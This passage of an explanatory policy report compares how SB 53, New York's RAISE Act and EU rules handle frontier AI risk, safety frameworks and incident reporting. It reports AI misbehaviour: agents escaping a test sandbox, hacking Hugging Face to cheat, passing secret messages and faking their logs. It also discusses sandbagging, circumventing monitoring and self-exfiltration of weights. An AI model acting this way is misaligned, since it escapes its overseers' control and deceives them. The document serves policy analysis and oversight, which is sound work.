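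That rule is an attempt to reconcile the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, and OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". The two are equivalent if "several months" means three. For example, if the normal rate on some test is 16 points a year, two years' worth of progress in one year gives 16 extra points, and so does progress at five times the normal rate for three months.

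Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Mythos Preview using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, well short of the fivefold threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

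Because the rule doesn't depend on a death toll, a developer can apply it without knowing how automated research might lead to a catastrophe. But it measures speed, and the scenario above is about oversight. A company could hand all its research to AI, progress at four times the old rate and never cross the threshold, even if nobody there understood the newest model. The rule also measures improvements made before the new model could help with research, so it may give a warning only after the next acceleration has begun.

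### Can developers set stricter tiers themselves?

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the 50-casualty figure is only a minimum. The law allows developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" when they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could have one tier for attacks that might kill hundreds and another, with much stronger safeguards, for anything that might kill everyone.

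Some developers already do something similar. Anthropic's lower tier for chemical and biological weapons covers "catastrophic damages", and its upper tier covers damage far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels. Anterola and colleagues also want companies to remain free to exceed the common minimum. So the law doesn't stop a developer from giving extinction extra weight, even though the definition doesn't.

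However, a developer can also choose to leave out risks that could lead to human extinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed one developer's framework that omitted loss of control and automated AI research without explaining why, and gave it a score of 10 percent for justifying its exclusions. That developer considered only risks for which it could identify a causal pathway and simulate at least one scenario. This rule would probably exclude a gradual loss of human influence, since nobody can simulate decades of economic and political change in a laboratory.

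Companies can also remove risk categories from their policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy discussed cyberattacks but postponed setting a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulated break-in in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview's higher score triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

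Competition makes strict tiers harder to keep. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker thresholds, its rivals face pressure to match them. A developer that added a tier for extinction would carry the burden alone, even though everyone would benefit, including its competitors.

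## What must developers plan and disclose before harm occurs?

Most of the duties in these laws apply before a model has hurt anyone. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules largely agree in requiring developers to publish a safety plan, look for dangerous capabilities, and take measures to prevent a catastrophe. The rules differ more on whether a company may release a model it has found to be dangerous.

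### The duties compared

| Law | Safety plan | Other duties before harm occurs | When the developer may not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Written safety protocol, before training starts | Ability to shut the model down; reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Written safety protocol, published with redactions | Test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests; appropriate safeguards | The model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
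| SB 53 | Published framework on ten topics | Transparency report at release; confidential summaries of risk from internal use | No rule beyond the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Published framework on the same ten topics, "in detail" | As in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The developer has not filed its disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None by name | Model evaluation; assessing and reducing systemic risk; cybersecurity | No fixed level of risk |
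| EU Code of Practice | Safety and Security Framework | Model Report to the AI Office; outside evaluators for most new models | The developer judges the remaining risk unacceptable by its own criteria |

SB 1047's duties would have started earliest, because developers would have needed a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training a model. The shutdown requirement was the duty most directly aimed at a model that resists its developer, but none of the later American laws includes it.

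The first version of the RAISE Act kept SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the New York State Senate's text, a developer's protocol had to specify protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if the developer carried them out successfully. The Attorney General could have asked to see the unredacted protocol, the National Law Review reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", which is misleading because strict liability applies however careful someone was, while this ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable.

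The deal with Governor Hochul removed New York's proposed ban on unreasonably dangerous frontier models. Large developers must still file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, but according to Morrison Foerster, the statement covers such things as the company's owners, addresses and contact people.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention a safety plan. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a forum post, points out that the plan comes from the Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code writes a framework covering all its systemic-risk models and a Model Report on each one, and gives both to the AI Office. Unlike California's reports, which are public online, the EU's go mainly to a regulator.

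The Code is also much more specific than SB 53 about testing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the Code's standards for the people who evaluate a model. They should have enough computing power and staff, access to a version with few safeguards if one exists, and preferably at least 20 business days before release. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. SB 53 only requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all, as long as its framework didn't promise otherwise.

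### What SB 53's ten topics say about misalignment

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. Six concern running a safety program in general: following national and international standards, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, keeping the framework up to date, responding to incidents, and making sure staff carry this out. The other four (thresholds, internal use, security, and oversight) bear more directly on misalignment.

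The framework has to describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. One threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. Capability thresholds suit weapons better than misalignment. A model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent is dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its own aims are, but a model that can deceive its developer may never try. SB 53's text on thresholds covers only what a model can do, while the EU's Code also covers a model's tendencies. Capability thresholds still have one big advantage for misalignment. Nobody yet has a reliable way to read a model's aims, and a developer doesn't need to know whether a model would try to escape if it is too weak to succeed.

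The company must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The California Legislature did not define "extensively". Twenty researchers trying out a new model for a week probably wouldn't count and thousands of copies writing the company's own code surely would, but developers will have to decide about the cases in between. The provision matters for misalignment because a model with the wrong aims could do damage inside the company months before any customer used it.

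The framework has to cover how the company protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does) from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties". A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To escape, a model would probably need to copy its weights too, but it's unclear whether a model can be an "internal party", since the phrase normally refers to people and companies. The Code clearly includes models. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must defend against at least non-state outsiders and insider threats, which include a model that tries to steal its own weights. In practice, security measures that stop a dishonest employee may well stop a model too, even if the legislators didn't have models in mind.

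SB 53 comes closest to naming misalignment when it requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A coding agent would circumvent oversight if, for example, it switched off the logs its supervisors used to check its work. But the requirement covers only catastrophic risk, so a company can leave out tampering that could not lead to harm on that scale.

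The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. This wording is weak because a company could write that it considers the risk of circumvention case by case, and it might be hard to prove that this doesn't describe its approach. The New York State Senate's amended text requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. Morrison Foerster calls the two states' frameworks identical, but Kodama and Chen think New York requires more detail, and the wording supports them. How much the difference matters will depend on the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can issue rules that add to what companies must report or publish.

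### What the public learns when a model comes out

A small frontier developer's transparency report can be very short, with no information about whether the model is dangerous. It lists the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

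SB 53 allows developers to publish the report when they release the model. If they do, outsiders can't find mistakes in the risk assessment until people are already using the model. The law provides no chance to object before release and doesn't require an official to approve the report.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute, one reader argued that this gives companies a reason to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. The reply was that companies can't stay silent altogether, because they have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. Both points seem right. Even if the rule makes executives more guarded in interviews, it could still be worth having, because a published risk assessment is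 of little use if the company can lie in it.

### What the state learns about internal use

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the third party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a very capable model for its own research for a year without publishing anything specific about it.

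A large frontier developer that assesses the catastrophic risk of using its own models internally must send a summary of its assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must do so every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The office also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that the law suddenly makes the office an important governing body for frontier AI.

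The public can't obtain the summaries under California's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. There is good reason to keep them confidential, since a summary might describe exactly how a model got around its monitoring or which of the company's defenses were weakest. But confidentiality also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the summaries are any good.

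The office may not check the summaries of internal risk either, because SB 53 requires it to review the incident reports that developers file but doesn't require it to review the summaries. The summaries also don't have to include the tests or data behind their conclusions. An official who read that a company considered the risk low would have little to compare that judgment with, unless several companies reported on similar models.

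The three-month gap between summaries is another difficulty. If a developer sends a summary on 1 April and starts using a much more capable model the next day, its next summary isn't due until July. If that model helps to build its successor in the meantime, the company may have already replaced it when the state first hears about it. The duty still gives the government regular written information about models the public can't see, which it didn't have before. New York's law has a similar duty, also with a three-month interval.

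### A company has to keep the promises it chooses to make

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but it doesn't specify how safe a model must be. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own commitments.

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, but by December 2025 only twelve companies had published one.

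The law could make careful companies less willing to be specific, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. For example, a company might promise not to use a model internally if the model disables monitoring in more than 1 in 1,000 tests. If the model does so in 5 out of 1,000 tests and the company uses it anyway, the company has clearly broken its framework. A competitor that wrote that it "may consider additional safeguards" could use the same model with little legal risk.

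Some frameworks became vaguer before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared versions of two of them. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a benchmark for models that speed up AI research, which gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or were lowering their standards.

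Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have helped in both cases, though the law doesn't say what counts as a good justification. An explanation also doesn't stop a developer from dropping a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell short. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasons at length, which let readers argue with the decision.

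Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the older scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. If the compliance framework is what binds Anthropic under SB 53, as its name suggests, some of the company's most detailed commitments may be in a policy that the state can't enforce as a framework. A company might reasonably keep experimental ideas out of a legal document. But readers who want to know what a company has to do, rather than what it says it will do, need to check which document they are reading.

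### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published by October 2025. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. One criterion might be whether a company states the most risk it will accept. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it didn't address it, 25 percent if it partly met it, and 100 percent if it met it as well as possible. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

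Scores in the current version of the study, from March 2026, are low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. (The first version, from December 2025, gave Anthropic 35 percent.) A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another but would still fall short of what the researchers expect of a mature industry.

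Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding risks that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. SB 53 doesn't require companies to look for such risks, but the EU's Code does, and that may gradually improve the frameworks of companies that signed it.

No company stated its acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI came fairly close on severity by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far above the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in California's SB 53. A safety plan built around OpenAI's definition could omit an attack that killed 200 people, which SB 53 requires a plan to address.

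A score of 18 percent rates a company's documents, and the company may do better or worse than they suggest. For example, xAI promised to share its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The study also gives credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

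### Weapons misuse gets more detail than misalignment

The companies' plans for reducing risk were weakest on loss of control, where scores were generally much lower than on misuse. On safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40 percent, and the other companies scored between 10 and 30 percent. On measures against loss of control, OpenAI led with 30 percent, nine companies scored 10 percent or less, and the median was 6 percent.

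The frameworks of four leading companies, as they stood in October 2025, show what lies behind these numbers.

| Company | Weapons and other misuse | Misalignment and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attackers should be very unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently | Promises to develop "an affirmative case" that the model is safe, with no road map |
| OpenAI | Aims to resist attempts to get around safeguards, monitor use, and limit some access to vetted users | Lists five aims, but no measurable threshold |
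| Google DeepMind | Lists safeguards it "may include" once a model reaches a dangerous level | Calls its levels "exploratory" and sets no acceptable risk |
| xAI | Sets a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion, and breaks a biological attack into five steps | Sets no limit |

OpenAI's framework was the most detailed on misalignment. It separated the danger into several abilities, including acting alone for long periods, copying itself, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on a test ("sandbagging"). Cohere, by contrast, rejected risks from autonomous and self-replicating models because it considered the research on them too immature.

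Cohere's reason is a weak argument for ignoring the danger, but research on misalignment is less mature than research on misuse. A company that fears misuse can refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious users and hire experts to try to break its safeguards. Tests of a misaligned model are less reliable, because the model might behave well only while people are testing it. Stelling and colleagues accept that the vague wording may reflect honest uncertainty. Even so, a company can publish a framework that complies with SB 53 while disclosing little about what it would do if it caught a model deceiving its staff.

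### An outside review of one safety case

Google DeepMind has published a much more detailed argument about misalignment than its framework contains. In 2025 its researchers wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They wanted to show that even if the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was misaligned, it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend.

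They argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. They then tested Gemini for these abilities and concluded that it did not have enough of them. The logic is sound, because if harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe. The conclusion therefore depends on whether harm does require both, and on whether the tests can show that an ability is missing.

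In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubted both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, using methods from industries where failures can kill people.

The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers needed a definition before they could assess its argument. Google DeepMind had written in another paper that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers looked at the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in New York's RAISE Act, and at a British government scale that puts severe loss of life at 101 to 1,000 deaths. They settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The dollar figure matches the RAISE Act's, and the number of deaths comes from the British scale. Statutory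 thresholds are modestly useful here because engineers can't judge whether a system is safe until someone specifies which harms count.

The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through ordinary checks, and a misaligned model with the same access might also need only one. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

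They also described a slower route to disaster, in which a model could weaken the company's safety systems without causing any harm itself, and a later model could exploit the weakness. The first model wouldn't have to be misaligned, since people who relied on it too heavily might let the systems decay.

The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The safety case had not ruled out sandbagging. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. And the case could soon go out of date. It relied on Gemini lacking stealth and situational awareness, but the skills behind them, such as planning and understanding what other people know,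 also make a model more useful, so the company was working to improve them.

Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would expect for a decision to release a model, but couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. They had little contact with the company while they worked. One contributor, Henry Papadatos, also worked on the scoring study, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. The reviewers also praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

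The reviewers could find these gaps only because Google DeepMind had published the whole argument. SB 53 would not have required that, since a transparency report only has to summarize a company's assessments and their results. The review also took three months, but a company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model.

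## Which warning signs of misalignment must be reported?

SB 53 requires developers to report very few warning signs of misalignment unless a model has already killed or injured someone. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm to have already happened, and only the fourth, a model deceiving its own developer, can count before then. The list had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's servers. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

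Reports of real events are especially useful for misalignment, because tests may not reveal it.

### SB 53's four critical safety incidents

The California Legislature counts any of these as a critical safety incident:

- Weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
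- Loss of control: people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and two further conditions hold.

A developer must report weight theft or loss of control if it injures even one person, however slightly. The threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion matters mainly for the catastrophe trigger. The hypothetical attack on a hospital network, in which an unsupervised agent killed 40 patients, falls below that threshold, but the developer would probably have to report it as a loss of control. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could still argue that nobody had lost control because it could have switched the agent off at any time.

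If developers have to report the theft of a model only after it causes harm, the state could hear about it long after the best time to act, if at all. Suppose a developer discovers that thieves have copied its best model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, so it doesn't have to report the theft. Six months later the thieves use the model to shut down equipment at a clinic, and a patient dies. The theft is now reportable, but the developer may never find out that its model was involved. The same problem would arise if a model copied its own weights to an outside server.

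### When deception counts

Only the deception trigger clearly applies before anyone is hurt, but both of its conditions limit it a lot. The deception has to happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A good reason to exclude evaluations is that companies try to provoke deception in them, and might run fewer if they had to tell the state every time they succeeded. But these tests have produced much of the evidence about misalignment. Probably none of the three examples in the Assembly committee's analysis would be a critical safety incident, because GPT-4 lied to a stranger, the chess-playing models cheated an opposing program, and researchers had built the blackmail scenario to see what Claude would do.

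The 50-casualty threshold also applies here, through the condition about catastrophic risk. Suppose a coding agent, in ordinary use, deletes the log entries that show it skipped a safety check. It has deceived its developer outside any test, but the developer must report this only if it shows a materially higher risk of a disaster on that scale. The developer could say the agent was only hiding sloppy work. Someone worried about misalignment would reply that a model that hides small things may also hide large ones. The developer decides first, and if it decides not to report, the state can't easily challenge that decision because it doesn't know about the incident.

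### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If a model escaped openly and seemed about to attack a water plant, SB 53 might not require its developer to report this under either deadline, because the model had neither hurt anyone nor deceived the developer. A sensible company would still call the police.

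The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The statute doesn't require logs or an explanation of the cause. Members of the public can submit reports through the same system, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the reports, anonymized and combined. That summary will contain little information if very few events qualify for reporting.

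### How the other laws differ

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The events were a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorized use of the model. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered critical harms that had already happened. Under both bills, the 72 hours could start once the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred.

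These triggers cover misalignment much better than SB 53's. A model that copied itself to an outside server would count because its weights had escaped, even if it had deceived no one. However, the word "demonstrably" could still let a company argue that a minor escape proved nothing about mass casualties.

New York's amended law uses California's narrower list of reportable events but, according to Cooley, keeps the 72-hour deadline and adds a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. New York will therefore receive reports of the same few events up to 12 days sooner than California. Both states let developers follow a designated federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. Developers that do so must send New York copies of their federal reports, but SB 53 accepts a federal rule even if it doesn't require any reports to California.

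In the EU, Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This covers more kinds of harm than SB 53 and doesn't specify a number of casualties. But Gomez and colleagues point out that it still requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

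Companies that sign the Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for the other harms. The five-day category matters most for misalignment, because it expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. The most natural reading is that signatories must report this even if nobody is hurt. On a stricter reading, the event must also meet Article 3(49), which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

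| Law | What triggers a report | Must harm have happened? | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Unrequested behavior, escaped or stolen weights, failed controls or unauthorized use, if it raises the risk of critical harm | No | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Almost the same list, plus actual critical harm | No | 72 hours | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division |
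| SB 53 | Weight theft, catastrophe, loss of control, deception | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
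| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | Mostly; arguable for cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office |

### How California narrowed its list

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 from a narrower bill into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. In September, before passing the bill, legislators cut back several parts of it, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the incident reports.

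Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the changes limited hacking reports to cases where someone was physically harmed. New York's bill still covered potential harm at the time. Winshell attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. That seems likely, given the long list of concessions in the Assembly committee's analysis, but companies also had a reasonable argument. Attackers constantly probe large companies' computers, and a state office that received a report of every intrusion might miss the important ones. But a requirement that the theft involve a frontier model's weights would already have filtered out most of those reports.

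*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the same round of amendments reduced protection for whistleblowers. The enacted chapter protects only employees responsible for incident risks, so a product engineer who noticed that a model had altered its logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees are one of the few ways the state could learn about an incident that a company had decided not to report.

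### Would triggers like these catch real incidents?

Gomez and colleagues designed their own triggers for deciding when an incident needs international attention, then applied them to ten incidents. Each incident received one of three results: "escalate", meaning that countries should coordinate a response; "alert", meaning that they should share information; or "discard".

Their framework is a flowchart with eight criteria. The first step is to check whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use. An incident then escalates immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights got out, or if its developer lost control of it. The next criterion groups incidents that share a cause, so that many small harms can count together. The rest cover the severity of the harm, whether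 it crosses borders, whether it causes permanent damage across borders, and whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a wider problem.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualized deepfakes with Grok | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
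| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
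| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best for a single severe event clearly traceable to AI, such as the espionage. It had more trouble with harms that build up gradually, such as the psychological harm and the deepfakes, which Grok users made at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues report that the framework escalated both for severity once it grouped the individual cases, but that neither incident reached the required level in any single category of harm on a scale with numerical definitions. Both results therefore depended partly on judgment, and another team might have decided differently.

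The coding agent is the example closest to misalignment. It received only an alert, although the framework is supposed to escalate any loss of developer control. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether an agent has escaped its operator or is doing what the operator wanted.

Gomez and colleagues used these cases and the text of the laws to identify four design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents. The most important one for misalignment is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed, when the danger comes earlier. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it, while the people who see the damage may not know which model caused it. The developer also has the least reason to volunteer what it knows. Public health rules address a similar problem by requiring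 countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues overstate how much theft of model weights a company has to report under SB 53. They write that theft counts if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage, but they cite section 1107, which is part of the whistleblower chapter. That chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine which employees it protects. The duty to report uses the definition in section 22757.11(d), which requires death or bodily injury. If thieves used a stolen model to destroy a company's records without hurting anyone, the model's developer wouldn't have to report the theft. The correction strengthens Gomez and colleagues' criticism, since the actual trigger is even narrower than the one they describe.

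A company might also assess each incident alone. If one model deceived its supervisors in 300 minor ways over a month, the company could decide that none of them showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Together, the incidents would be much more worrying than any one of them, but SB 53 has no rule for combining them. EU rules do require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

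Gomez and colleagues criticize incident laws for using triggers that a company can't test, such as the EU's on fundamental rights, and for being written around events with a beginning and an end. Some harms are "standing conditions", which affect many people all the time. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of its weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, which can't be reported as an event on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses rise above it. A similar rule might help detect a gradual loss of human influence, which would probably never produce a distinct incident to report. But regulators would first have to agree on what to measure and what level is normal.

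### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release. They were running with reduced safeguards, which is common in capability tests.

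The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. These details come from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI allowed to investigate.

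This is strong evidence of misalignment in the sense used here, because the agents pursued an aim their developer didn't intend and hid some of their actions. It is much weaker evidence that they had any goal beyond a good test result. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

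### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local's account of the hearing doesn't record which condition he thought was not met. No court has ruled on the question, so what follows is an interpretation of the statute.

Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the breach meets neither the weight-theft trigger nor the loss-of-control trigger, even though it looks very much like a loss of control. The catastrophe trigger requires harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. This most naturally means a disaster above the casualty or dollar threshold, and the breach came nowhere near either. Reading the trigger to also cover smaller harm from an event that might have been catastrophic seems a stretch.

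The deception trigger is much closer to being met. Faking activity logs is a deceptive technique that would make it harder for OpenAI to monitor its agents. The agents did this during an evaluation, but the trigger's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and there is no sign that it wanted the agents to deceive it or attack a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Only the deception trigger has this exclusion, and many evaluations don't qualify for it, so Mission Local's summary that SB 53 covers only incidents outside an evaluation is too broad.

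There is also a good argument that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. If hundreds of agents can coordinate a break-in at one company, they might also do it at a hospital or a power station, where people could die. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it. That reply is not very convincing, because almost any incident reveals an existing risk, and if that ruled out reporting, the trigger would hardly ever apply.

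METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, after Snow testified, so the state may have reached its view without knowing about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but at Hugging Face the models themselves carried out the attack and hid evidence from their developer, which is close to what the deception trigger describes.

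The other laws would probably have produced different answers, where they applied at all:

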